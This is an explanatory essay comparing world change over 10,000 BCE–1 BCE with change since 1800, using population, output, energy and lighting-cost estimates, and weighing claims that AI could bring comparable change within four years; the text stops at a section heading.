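# The pace of change since 1800 compared with 10,000 BCE to 1 BCE, and whether four years could match it

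## The comparison and the terms it needs

Accelerating change is the idea that human societies change faster now than they once did, and may change faster still. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had talked about technology speeding up towards a point after which human affairs could not continue as before. One way to examine the idea is to ask whether periods of very different lengths contained about the same amount of change.

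The claim is that the last two hundred years changed the world about as much as the ten thousand years before the Common Era did, or more, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring a comparable amount of change in some future four-year period. Each later period is a fiftieth as long as the one before it. The ratio makes the claim easy to remember, but it comes from a choice of round numbers, not from a law of history.

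The years from 10,000 BCE through 1 BCE number exactly ten thousand, and 1 CE follows directly because the calendar has no year 0. Two hundred years before 2026 is 1826, though writers often round the start to 1800, by which time Britain was industrialising. The roughly eighteen centuries from 1 CE to the 1820s belong to neither period. They include printing, gunpowder, Newton's physics and the first lasting contact between Europe and the Americas, so the claim that the last two hundred years outdid all earlier history is larger than the one considered here.

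### Published versions of the claim

Ajeya Cotra comes closest on the size of the change. She has worked on AI forecasting and strategy since 2018, for much of that time at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In February 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast, that she sees a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. She called this "10,000 years of progress rather than 25 years of progress". She was criticising the way many people now expect AI that can do everything humans can, but still picture 2050 as about as far from 2025 as 2025 was from 2000. She had met this thinking on a conference panel, where about seven of the ten panellists expected such AI by 2030, but eight of the ten expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following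 decade.

Cotra's statement allows about twenty-five years rather than four, but it also covers more change, because the span from hunter-gatherers to the present includes the last two hundred years as well as everything before them. She had earlier described a shorter period, with a thousand years of scientific progress fitting into five or ten, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on Thinking Clearly in a Rapidly Changing World* (November 2022).

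The popular version of the comparison is a thought experiment from the blogger Tim Urban's essay *The AI Revolution* (2015). Urban imagined bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the cars, recorded music and phones might shock him so badly that he died. If the man then went back the same number of years, to about 1500, and brought someone to 1750, that person would be surprised but would survive. To cause a fatal shock, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BCE and fetch a hunter-gatherer who had never seen a city. The hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language, to do the same. Urban called the amount of progress needed for a fatal shock a "Die Progress Unit". By his count, one unit took over 100,000 years, the next about 12,000 and the next a couple of hundred, and the one after that might take only a couple of decades.

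The experiment is vivid, and it makes one fair comparison, since 1500 to 1750 and 1750 to 2015 are nearly the same length. But it is a weak measurement, because nobody can observe the shock and the answer depends on who travels and what the host shows him. A threshold is also crude, because a change barely big enough to kill the traveler counts the same as one ten times larger. Urban borrowed his forecast from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It holds that the world of 2030 might astonish people from 2015 as much as 2015 would astonish the man from 1750. Eleven of those fifteen years have passed. A visitor from 2015 would find today's conversational software startling, but would still know how to use the kitchen, the bus and the airport.

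Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a more careful version of the argument on his blog, Cold Takes. He held that the last few million years were more eventful than the several billion before them, and that the last few hundred years were more eventful than the several million before those. The next few decades could then be the most eventful of all, but he made this conditional on a further acceleration, which he thinks AI could cause. "Eventful" has no unit, so readers can't check the ranking directly, but the argument has the same structure, in which each period is shorter than the last and at least as much happens in it.

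One can accept the size of the change but reject the timetable. Second Thoughts' blog essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* discounts any AI revolution in the next few years, a view that gets its author called a sceptic. But it argues there is a strong case that, within fifty years, people will build AI that matters as much as the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, which it ranks above farming and the Industrial Revolution. That timetable conflicts with a claim about four years, but differs from Cotra's claim about 2050 by only a couple of decades.

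### The world at four dates

Around 10,000 BCE nearly everyone hunted and gathered. Settled societies and farming began between 10,000 and 15,000 years ago, according to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology. The period therefore opens with the first villages and the first experiments in cultivation. People had controlled fire for perhaps a million years, but they had no writing, wheels or cities.

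By 1 BCE farmers fed most of the world's people, and the Roman and Han Chinese empires each governed tens of millions of people by written law. The Roots of Progress lists the great inventions of the agricultural era, and most were already in use, including metalworking, pottery, the loom, the plough, gears and pulleys, the watermill, wagons, ships and credit. The spinning wheel, printing and cannon came later, between 1 BCE and 1800. Progress had still been slow, with thousands of years between the first farms and the first wheels and written records.

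A farmer from Roman Italy would have recognised most of the tools on a European farm in the 1820s. Muscle, wind and falling water still powered most of the world's work, and a letter travelled only as fast as a horse or ship could carry it. But doctors had been vaccinating against smallpox for a generation, and in 1825 the Stockton and Darlington Railway in northern England began running steam locomotives on a public line.

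Electric light, antibiotics, radio, nuclear weapons and the internet have all arrived since 1800, and vaccination has wiped out smallpox. The Wright brothers flew for less than a minute in 1903, and people landed on the moon 66 years later. Max Roser highlights that interval in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) because many people lived to see both events.

Someone impressed by farming, writing and cities will say that the period from 10,000 BCE to 1 BCE brought more change, since everything later rests on them, while someone impressed by what an ordinary person can now do or survive will choose the period since 1800. Counting inventions doesn't settle the question, because the lists depend on what the compiler thinks worth listing. A firmer answer requires a quantity to compare and a few terms for how quantities grow.

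### Growth rates, factors and doublings

Economists look first at gross world product, or "output" for short, which is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, corrected for price changes. The same terms apply to population or energy use.

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. If output goes from 100 to 102, it has grown by 2%. The factor of increase is the quantity at the end of a period divided by the quantity at the start: a town that goes from 50 people to 400 has grown by a factor of 8. (Newspapers would call that a 700% increase, which is correct and a common source of muddle.)

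The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates it well when the rate is low, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 0.1% a year doubles in about 700. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gives those two rates as rough guesses for the most advanced economies today and for the world of 3000 BCE.

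Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. At 2% a year, 100 becomes 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Ten thousand years of growth at that rate would multiply the starting quantity by a number with 87 digits. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, points out that the galaxy doesn't hold enough atoms to keep today's growth going for that long. By the same arithmetic, the world economy did not grow at anything like 2% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 BCE.

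Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, a quantity might grow by 1% a year when its size is 1, 2% when its size is 2, and 4% when its size is 4, with the rate always proportional to the size. Starting from 1, its size after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*/100). The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the next 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit within the first 100 years, and at year 100 the formula divides by zero.

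Cotra used the same kind of series in the Future of Life Institute episode, with doubling times of a year, then six months, then three. She said that a naive extension of the historical record reaches infinity around 2050. She doesn't expect that to happen, because physical limits would stop the growth, the speed of light if nothing else. She takes the mathematics to suggest a period of much faster growth before a levelling off.

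Popular writing, including Urban's, tends to call any acceleration "exponential", which is misleading here because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. At 2% a year, a quantity grows by a factor of about 52 every two hundred years. Ten thousand years contain fifty such periods, each multiplying the result of the one before, so under exponential growth a two-hundred-year period can never match a ten-thousand-year period by factor of increase. If the last two hundred years did match the ten thousand in that sense, the percentage rate must have risen, either smoothly, as in hyperbolic growth, or in jumps.

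When a quantity grows by the same factor each period, the amount it adds keeps rising. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last doubling adds 8, and all the earlier ones together add 7. Each new doubling of any steadily doubling quantity likewise adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so a recent period can have "added more than all of previous history" even if the percentage growth rate never rose.

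### What it would take for four years to exceed the past

Suppose, for illustration, that some quantity grew eightfold in the ten thousand years before the Common Era and eightfold again in the last two hundred years. Eightfold growth is three doublings, and the table shows the pace needed to complete them in each length of time.

| Length of period | Average growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
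| 10,000 years | 0.02% | about 3,300 years |
| 200 years | 1.05% | about 67 years |
| 4 years | 68% | 16 months |

People who say that a four-year period could exceed these may mean only that the rate could be faster. In that sense, four years beat the last two hundred if growth averages more than 1.05% a year, or a little over 4% in total. An ordinary boom is enough, and so is a rebound after a war or a slump, when an economy is only returning to a level it had already reached. Four years is short enough for such fluctuations to matter, which they would not over two centuries.

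They may instead mean as much total change in four years as in one of the long periods. In the example, that is an eightfold rise, which takes growth of 68% a year. In practice the quantity may have grown by different factors in the two long periods, so matching the ten thousand years and matching the two hundred are separate targets, and one may be far harder than the other. It also matters whether "as much" refers to factors or amounts. The quantity rose from 1 to 8 in the older period, a gain of 7. To gain another 7, it only has to rise from 8 to 15, which takes 17% a year for four years. That is a quarter of the rate needed for another eightfold rise, though still extraordinary by most standards.

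The most ambitious reading is that the time needed for a given amount of change fell fifty-fold once and is about to fall fifty-fold again. This requires the last two hundred years to have matched the ten thousand, and the four years to match the two hundred. If the two hundred years fell well short of the ten thousand, four years might still equal the two hundred, but there would be no fifty-fold pattern to continue. If the pattern held and continued, the same amount of change would take 29 days after the four years ended.

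Urban's figures only partly support the fifty-fold pattern. His unit of shock shortens about forty-five-fold, from about 12,000 years to the 265 years between 1750 and 2015. The previous step, from a little over 100,000 years to 12,000, is only about eight- or nine-fold. He forecasts a couple of decades for the next unit, which implies a step of about thirteen-fold, whereas another fifty-fold step would make it about five years.

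## World population and output in the two periods

The eightfold rises in the worked example were only an illustration. In the most widely used long-run estimates, world output grew about fiftyfold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and about sixtyfold between 1800 and 2000. The two periods look alike by that measure. But nobody recorded world population or output in the earlier period, so scholars have estimated the older figures from scattered evidence and a few assumptions, which affect the result considerably.

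### Counting people before censuses

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) is a Dutch project that maps population and farmland from 10,000 BCE onwards, mainly for climate modellers. In *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) estimated that there were 4.4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 19 million in 5000 BCE, 232 million in 1 CE and 943 million in 1800. DataHub's *HYDE*, a copy of a later version, has almost the same totals for 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and continues to 2023, when the population was about 7.9 billion.

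HYDE's population figures for the years since 1950 come from the United Nations. For earlier dates, the HYDE team relied largely on three books, among them Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The team divided the totals among modern provinces and spread people over the map according to soil, slope and distance from water. The maps have cells only about nine kilometres across, but this detail does not improve the estimate of world population in 10,000 BCE.

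The other main series, published by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 900 million in 1800. These figures are similar to HYDE's, but the long-run series draw on one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traced the economic historian Angus Maddison's early population figures and found that those before 1500 rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Maddison is one of HYDE's three main sources, so some of the agreement comes from counting the same atlas twice.

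The estimates also differ widely for the middle of the period. Kremer estimates 5 million people in 5000 BCE, about a quarter of HYDE's figure, while Blaxter put the number about eight times higher than other authorities did.

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give their population totals error margins of ±95% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±10% for 1800 and ±1% for 2000. They based these margins partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, so the margins are not statistical confidence intervals. Published estimates range from 1 million to 20 million people for 10,000 BCE, though most are below 6 million, and from 170 million to 330 million for 1 CE.

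### Estimating income without accounts

Total world output is population multiplied by output per person, which equals average income for the world as a whole. Economists express output in international dollars, which correct for inflation and for price differences between countries.

The standard source for incomes from 1 CE onwards is Maddison's work, which colleagues have continued since his death as the Maddison Project. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) describes the current version. Contributing historians estimate a country's output from surviving evidence such as tax records, wages, trade figures and early censuses. In an earlier chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden graded the estimates from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (a range of proxies). Every region gets a 1 from 1950 onwards. For 1820, western Europe, East Asia,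 and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (graded as one group) get a 3, and everywhere else gets a 4. According to the project's notes, reproduced by Our World in Data (2025), no official statistics fully cover output anywhere before 1900.

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) joins Maddison's early figures to modern World Bank data. The series has only five data points before 1820, for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700.

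Maddison filled much of the gap by assuming that people in any subsistence society had an average income of $400 a year in 1990 prices, just enough to keep them alive and the population steady. The economic historian Gregory Clark criticised this assumption in his review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*. Of the 27 incomes Maddison lists for the year 1000, Clark counted 26 between $400 and $450. He calculated that $400 buys about three-quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, or 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. Anthropologists who recorded the diets of surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators found a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it from meat, which would cost at least twice Maddison's figure. Skeletal evidence also suggests that $400 is too low. Stone Age European men were about 169 cm tall, a centimetre taller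 than Englishmen around 1820, when England was one of the richest countries in the world.

Clark called Maddison's figures before 1820 "fictions". He argued that the growth in them results from the income Maddison assumed for subsistence. If Maddison had set subsistence at $700, he would have found no growth in income per person between 1 CE and 1820.

Most writers who need figures back to 10,000 BCE use a table from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) by the economist J. Bradford De Long. He took his population data from Kremer but had to estimate incomes. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He used this relationship to estimate average income at each earlier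 date from the rate of population growth. A population growing by 0.04% a year would have had about $47 more per person than one that was not growing.

This is a Malthusian assumption. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until it cancels any gain in living standards, which may well be roughly right for farming societies. Hanson (2000) argued that population estimates give a reasonable picture of output up to about 1500, because income stayed nearly constant. But De Long's early output figures are derived from population estimates and this assumption, so they contain no evidence about output itself. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a blog post by a historian, objects to the whole exercise because people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. It is hard to say what $344 a year means for a forager who never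 bought anything. In a note to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long wrote that his thinking on several points had changed and that the series needed updating.

### The comparison

De Long's table has faults, but it is the most convenient basis for the comparison because it covers all the dates with one method and one set of prices, in 1990 international dollars. It has no row for 1820, but it has rows for 1800 and 2000. The paper dates from 1998, so its figures for 2000 are a short projection.

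| | Population (millions) | Output per person | Total output (billions) | Total output, corrected for new goods (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $344 | $1.38 | $0.37 |
| 1 CE | 170 | $404 | $68.65 | $18.50 |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650 | $175 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $38,282 | $41,017 |
| **Factor of increase**, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 43 | 1.17 | 50 | 50 |
| **Factor of increase**, 1800 to 2000 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 59 | 234 |
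| **Doublings**, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| **Doublings**, 1800 to 2000 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| **Average growth a year**, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.038% | 0.0016% | 0.039% | 0.039% |
| **Average growth a year**, 1800 to 2000 | 0.98% | 1.07% | 2.06% | 2.77% |

Uncorrected for new goods, total output grew by a factor of about 50 over the ten thousand years, from $1.38 billion to $68.65 billion, and by a factor of 59 over the two hundred, from $650 billion to $38,282 billion. Each period therefore contains a little under six doublings, with a quarter of a doubling more in the later one.

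Output doubled a similar number of times in each period, but the second period was a fiftieth as long. Output therefore grew about 53 times as fast in the second period, at 2.06% a year compared with 0.039% in the first.

The two periods had similar total growth, but from different sources. In the ten thousand years before the Common Era, almost all of it came from population, which accounted for 5.4 of the 5.6 doublings. Since 1800 the split has been nearly even, with 2.8 doublings from population and 3.1 from income. The number of people the world could feed therefore changed more in the earlier period, when population grew by a factor of 43, against 7 since 1800. Living standards for the average person have changed far more since 1800, with income rising more than eightfold, compared with about a sixth in the earlier period. The two periods are level only when population and income are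 multiplied together.

In absolute terms, output and population grew far more in the recent period. Annual world output rose by $67 billion between 10,000 BCE and 1 BCE and by about $37,600 billion in the two hundred years after 1800, roughly 560 times as much. In the late 1980s, it was growing fast enough to match the earlier gain in about a month. Population rose by 166 million in the earlier period and by 5.4 billion in the recent one.

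Modern estimates for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries roughly agree with De Long's. In *GDP per capita since 1820*, Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) found that income per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. Population rose nearly sevenfold over the same years, so output grew nearly seventyfold.

The factors of 50 and 59 are close partly because De Long's table stops at 2000. World output has a little more than doubled since then, so it grew by a factor of about a hundred from 1825 to 2025, one doubling more than in the earlier period.

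### Correcting for new kinds of goods

Converting old output into modern prices works fairly well for bread and cloth, which people made in both 1800 and 2000. It does not work for antibiotics or telephones, which no one in 1800 could have bought at any price, and the usual method does not account for that. De Long wrote that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his own income if he could spend it only on things that existed before 1800, but the standard figures would show no loss from that restriction.

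De Long had been reading William Nordhaus, who argued in a study of lighting that ordinary price indexes miss much of the gain from new technology. De Long's own correction is cruder and draws on some economic models in which true output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. He judged that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that had not existed in 1800. If the old kinds make up a quarter of the range, the range has quadrupled, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four. He called this "somewhat arbitrary".

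The correction raises the recent increase in output per person from 8.5-fold to 34-fold and the increase in total output from 59-fold to 234-fold, adding two doublings to each. With the correction, total output doubled almost eight times in the recent period, compared with fewer than six times in the earlier one. The recent growth rate is then about 70 times the earlier rate, up from 53 times without the correction.

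De Long prefers the corrected series, but it is a poor guide to this comparison because he corrected only the period since 1800. The ten thousand years before the Common Era also brought new kinds of goods, including wine, iron tools, wheeled transport, written contracts and bread from farmed grain. Suppose that three-quarters of what people consumed in 1 CE was of kinds unknown in 10,000 BCE, which does not seem far-fetched. The same rule would then multiply the earlier period's factor by four, from 50 to 200, and the two periods' factors would again be nearly equal. Leaving the correction out of both periods is fairer unless someone can estimate it for both. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, also uses the uncorrected figures in its analysis *Historical economic growth trends*.

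### How far errors could move the result

Nearly all the uncertainty is in the earlier period, and most of it comes from the population estimate for 10,000 BCE. The early factor for output doubles to 100 if there were 2 million people then instead of 4 million, and halves to 25 if there were 8 million. The most extreme published estimates for 10,000 BCE and 1 CE give a population rise of anywhere from 8.5-fold to 330-fold over the ten thousand years. The range for 1800 to 2000 is far narrower, from 5.6-fold to 7.6-fold, even with HYDE's error margin for 1800.

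Income matters less, though Clark's evidence could still change the result. If foragers in 10,000 BCE and farmers in 1 CE were equally well off, the early factor for output falls from 50 to 43. If farming made people a third poorer, it falls to 28. Incomes in 1800 are also uncertain, and raising that year's average by a third would cut the recent factor from 59 to 44. With errors this large, 50 and 59 are practically the same, and it might be more careful to say only that output grew by some tens of times in both periods.

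The difference in yearly growth rates is much more certain, because even a huge error in the ancient figures becomes small when spread over ten thousand years. The extreme population figures imply that early output grew between 0.023% and 0.06% a year. Recent growth is about 90 times the lower rate and 35 times the higher one. Any plausible revision of the ancient figures would still leave growth in the earlier period very slow.

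### Checks from archaeology

The population series share many sources, so a different kind of evidence is useful. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) uses radiocarbon dates, which give the age of charcoal, bone and other organic remains. More people leave more hearths and rubbish, so the number of dated remains from each century is a rough indicator of how population changed, once researchers allow for older material being more likely to have decayed or eroded away. The paper fits a growth rate to the dates from foraging societies in what are now Wyoming and Colorado, and compares it with rates for European societies that were taking up farming.

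Both came out at about 0.04% a year, and they concluded that populations worldwide grew at around that rate for most of the past 12,000 years. Over ten thousand years, that rate multiplies a population by about 55, close to the factors of 43 from Kremer's figures and 53 from HYDE's. The close match is a little lucky, because a rate of 0.03% would give a factor of 20 and 0.05% would give 148. The method therefore confirms the rough size of the increase but can't determine the exact factor. The number of dates also depends partly on where archaeologists have chosen to dig.

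The radiocarbon result is more helpful for the disputed first half of the period. Kremer's figures imply that population grew by less than 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, about a ninth of the radiocarbon rate. HYDE's imply 0.03% a year, which is much closer and so a reason to trust HYDE over Kremer, and therefore over De Long, for those five thousand years.

Ice cores provide a check on economic activity rather than population. Ancient smelters extracted silver from lead ores, and the wind carried some of the lead to Greenland, where each year's snow buried it. Hong and colleagues reported in 1994 that Greenland ice from about 500 BCE to 300 CE contains roughly four times the natural concentration of lead. In 2018, McConnell and colleagues measured lead in a Greenland core at a resolution finer than a year, from 1100 BCE to 800 CE, and used a model of atmospheric transport to estimate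 how much Europe emitted. Emissions rose as the Phoenicians expanded across the Mediterranean, peaked under the early Roman Empire, dropped sharply at the time of the Antonine plague in the second century, and stayed low for more than five hundred years.

Lead in the ice tracks mining and coinage in one part of the world, so a fourfold rise in lead can't be converted into a rise in world output. But the ice records economic activity year by year, which De Long's table does not. It supports the idea that economies expanded over the last thousand years BCE, and it shows that ancient economies could shrink for centuries.

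### Growth within each period

Growth over the ten thousand years was heavily concentrated towards the end, which an average does not show. The table breaks De Long's uncorrected output series into shorter periods.

| Interval | Factor of increase | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 1.4 | 0.007% |
| 5000 to 3000 BCE | 3.1 | 0.06% |
| 3000 to 1000 BCE | 4.0 | 0.07% |
| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 2.9 | 0.11% |
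| 1800 to 1850 | 1.5 | 0.75% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 2.2 | 1.6% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 2.6 | 1.9% |
| 1950 to 2000 | 7.1 | 4.0% |

The first five thousand years produced less than half a doubling, and the last five thousand produced more than five doublings. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) identifies 4000 to 3000 BCE as one of only two sudden accelerations in the record. Output doubled in that thousand years, although it had never before doubled within four thousand years. The other acceleration, which is less certain, came in the preceding six thousand years, around the start of farming. Both findings use data drawn mostly from De Long, and therefore depend on Kremer's very low population estimate for 5000 BCE. On HYDE's figures, population was already doubling about every 2,400 years between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and the jump after 4000 BCE looks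 much less sudden.

De Long's output series never falls between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, but its entries are centuries apart, so it could easily miss a collapse and recovery. It can also contain falls that may never have happened. AI Impacts noted that output declined between 1100 and 1300 CE, which is between the two periods. Population in De Long's table rises over those years, from 320 million to 360 million. Output falls only because population growth stalled after 1200 and his rule assigns low income to periods of slow population growth. In his alternative series, which holds income constant before 1500, output rises. The drop in population from 370 million to 350 million between 1340 and 1400, the years of the Black Death, does not depend on the rule.

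Growth was also uneven over the last two hundred years. Nearly half of the doublings came after 1950, and only about a tenth came in the first fifty years. Much of the world had no part in the early growth. Bolt and van Zanden report that income per person in China fell by about a third in the eighteenth century and then hardly changed in the nineteenth. Setbacks also occurred later. De Long's figure for world income per person is slightly lower for 1930 than for 1925. Growth in his series peaked in the 1960s at 5.2% a year and had dropped to 3.2% by the 1980s.

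## Energy, light, inventions and daily life as measures of change

World output rose by similar factors in the two periods, but De Long inferred his ancient figures largely from population. Some other measures also show a near tie, one shows the recent period ahead by a factor of thousands, and a few show the earlier period ahead.

### Morris's index of social development

The best-known attempt to express a society's development as one number is *Social Development* (2010), by Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University. Morris set out to measure how well a society masters its surroundings and gets things done. He stressed that a higher score does not make people better or happier.

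Morris wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, so he compared only two regions. His West starts with the first farmers of south-west Asia and his East with those of China's Yellow and Yangzi valleys. At each date he scored only the most developed part of each region, which he called its core. The Western core moves from south-west Asia to Roman Italy, then to north-western Europe, and by 2000 to the United States.

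The index has four components. Energy capture is all the energy a person uses in a day, including food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. Organisation is the size of the largest city. War-making capacity is military power, and information technology combines literacy and numeracy with the reach of tools for storing and sending information. For each component, the core that did best in 2000 gets 250 points, and other scores are proportional. Americans each used about 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, which scores 250 points, so Morris's estimate of 38,000 for 1800 scores about 41.

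| Western core | Energy | Organisation | War-making | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.45 |
| 1 CE | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |
| **Factor**, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 6.2 | – | – | – | 7.9 |
| **Factor**, 1800 to 2000 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 500 | 860 | 17.9 |

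The series begins in 14,000 BCE, near the end of the ice age, when both regions score 4.36. In both regions, the score grew by a larger factor between 1800 and 2000 than between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, but not by much. The Western score rose about eightfold (three doublings) in the earlier period and about eighteenfold (a little over four doublings) in the later one. The Eastern score rose 7.8-fold and 11.3-fold over the same periods.

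The energy column shows a sixfold rise in each period. The early rise conflicts with the usual assumption that living standards hardly moved before 1800, which Morris rejects because it is based only on food. People can't eat much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day or much more than 3,000 for long, but they can use far more energy in fuel, houses, clothes and tools. He thinks people in Roman Italy may have used 25,000 kilocalories a day apart from food.

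These estimates are rough. Morris started from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without citing sources, and adjusted it using archaeology and economic history. The tie depends on the United States, which uses a lot of energy. Energy capture in the Eastern core rose nearly sevenfold in the earlier period but less than threefold between 1800 and 2000, when the core included Japan.

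City size favours the earlier period more clearly. The largest Western settlement scored 0.01 in 7000 BCE and 9.36 by 1 CE, when Rome had about a million people. The score rose more than 900-fold, though the starting figure is small and heavily rounded. In 1800, no city in the Western core was as large as Rome had been.

### How the weighting affects the result

Morris gave the four components equal points because he saw no good reason to favour any of them, following the principle behind the anthropologist Raoul Naroll's 1956 index. But components with equal weight in 2000 have very unequal weight at other dates. War-making and information technology together contribute less than one of the index's 51 points in 1800 but 500 of its 906 points in 2000, which is 58% of the rise between those dates. Without them, the index again rises by about the same factor in both periods, 7.9-fold in the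 earlier one and 8.2-fold in the later one.

The choice of 2000 as the reference year matters just as much, even when the underlying estimates stay the same. If Morris had used 1 CE instead and given the Roman core 250 points for each component, his index would have risen about 25-fold over the previous ten thousand years. That is more than the 18-fold rise his actual index gives for 1800 to 2000. If he had set the four components equal in 1800, the rise since then would be about 350-fold.

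Some of the estimates are also close to pure judgement. For information technology, Morris scored literacy and numeracy, then multiplied the result by a number for the available technology. He used 2.5 for the United States in 2000 and 0.01 for Japan in 1900, which had little electrical communication. Most of the enormous growth in this component therefore comes from the multipliers he chose.

Morris accepts that his scores are "bound to be wrong", but found that his conclusions about the history of East and West would survive errors of 10%, though not 20%. An error of 20% would hardly matter for the comparison here, where the factors are 8 and 18, but his test doesn't cover the choice of weights. He considered using energy alone, which gives a curve of similar shape, but decided against it because energy use per person only about doubled during the twentieth century, while war-making capacity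 rose fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. This is a fair objection to relying on energy alone, but it doesn't justify any particular weighting.

### The projection of 5,000 points

Morris also extended his index forwards, and expected both regions to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. He told 80,000 Hours that this would be about four times as much change in a century as in all the time since the ice age. The result surprised him, and he suspects that such change would transform what it means to be human. He also said that there is no evidence that the future will simply continue the recent past, and that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries.

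Morris's projection is less radical than "four times as much change" suggests, because it continues roughly the same percentage growth for another century. The Western score grew 5.3-fold between 1900 and 2000, and going from 906 points to 5,000 would be a 5.5-fold increase. The "four times" comes from subtracting points, which gives a projected gain of about 4,100, compared with about 900 since the ice age.

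Four years have probably already added more points to the Western score than the ten thousand years before the Common Era did. The score rose by 38 points between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. At the twentieth century's average percentage growth rate, it would gain about 60 points in the four years after 2000. Proportionally, however, it would rise only 7% in those four years, compared with an eightfold rise in the earlier period.

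### The price of light

Lighting avoids the problem of weights because a lumen, the standard unit of visible light, is the same whether it comes from a wood fire or a bulb. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, traced the cost of light from prehistory to the late twentieth century. He took some of the measurements himself, using wood fires, oil lamps and a light meter, according to BBC News' *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

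He expressed the cost of light in hours of work, which allows comparison between societies that use different money, or none. The usual quantity is 1,000 lumen-hours. A candle, at about 13 lumens, takes 77 hours to produce that much, while an old 60-watt bulb takes about 70 minutes. The prehistoric figure in the table comes from HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*. The others follow from figures in Matt Ridley's book *The Rational Optimist*, which Big Think quotes.

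| Date | Source of light | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Old Stone Age | wood fire | 58 hours |
| 1750 BCE | sesame-oil lamp | 42 hours |
| 1800 | tallow candle | 5.4 hours |
| 1880 | kerosene lamp | 14 minutes |
| 1950 | incandescent bulb | 7 seconds |
| 1990s | compact fluorescent bulb | 0.4 seconds |

An hour's work bought about 45,000 times as much light in the 1990s as in 1800, which is more than fifteen doublings. From the Old Stone Age to 1800, that amount rose only about elevenfold. There is no figure for 1 CE, but the rise from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE was probably smaller, since the elevenfold total includes another eighteen centuries.

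Much of the gain came from better lamps, and the rest came from cheaper energy and higher wages. HumanProgress puts a whale-oil (spermaceti) candle at about 0.1 lumens per watt and a compact fluorescent bulb at about 68, which makes the bulb nearly 700 times as efficient.

Ordinary price indices miss most of this because they track the prices of products such as candles and lamps rather than the price of the light they give. Imagine a candle that costs 10 pence and gives 100 units of light, and a new lamp that costs 20 pence to run and gives 1,000. A statistician tracks the price of candles until people stop buying them, then tracks the price of lamps instead. If neither price changes, the index shows no change, even though the cost of each unit of light fell by four-fifths when people switched. Nordhaus calculated that, since about 1800, traditional indices had overstated the growth in the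 price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and understated the growth in its output by the same factor.

Nordhaus inferred that real wages and output may have grown much faster than the official figures imply. But light is close to the most favourable example he could have chosen. Bread and haircuts, for example, have not become thousands of times better since 1800. The value of more light also falls quickly once a room is bright enough to read in, so it hasn't made anyone 45,000 times better off. The lighting figures are strong evidence that output statistics understate recent change, but they can't be used to correct the statistics for the whole economy.

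### Which technologies people had

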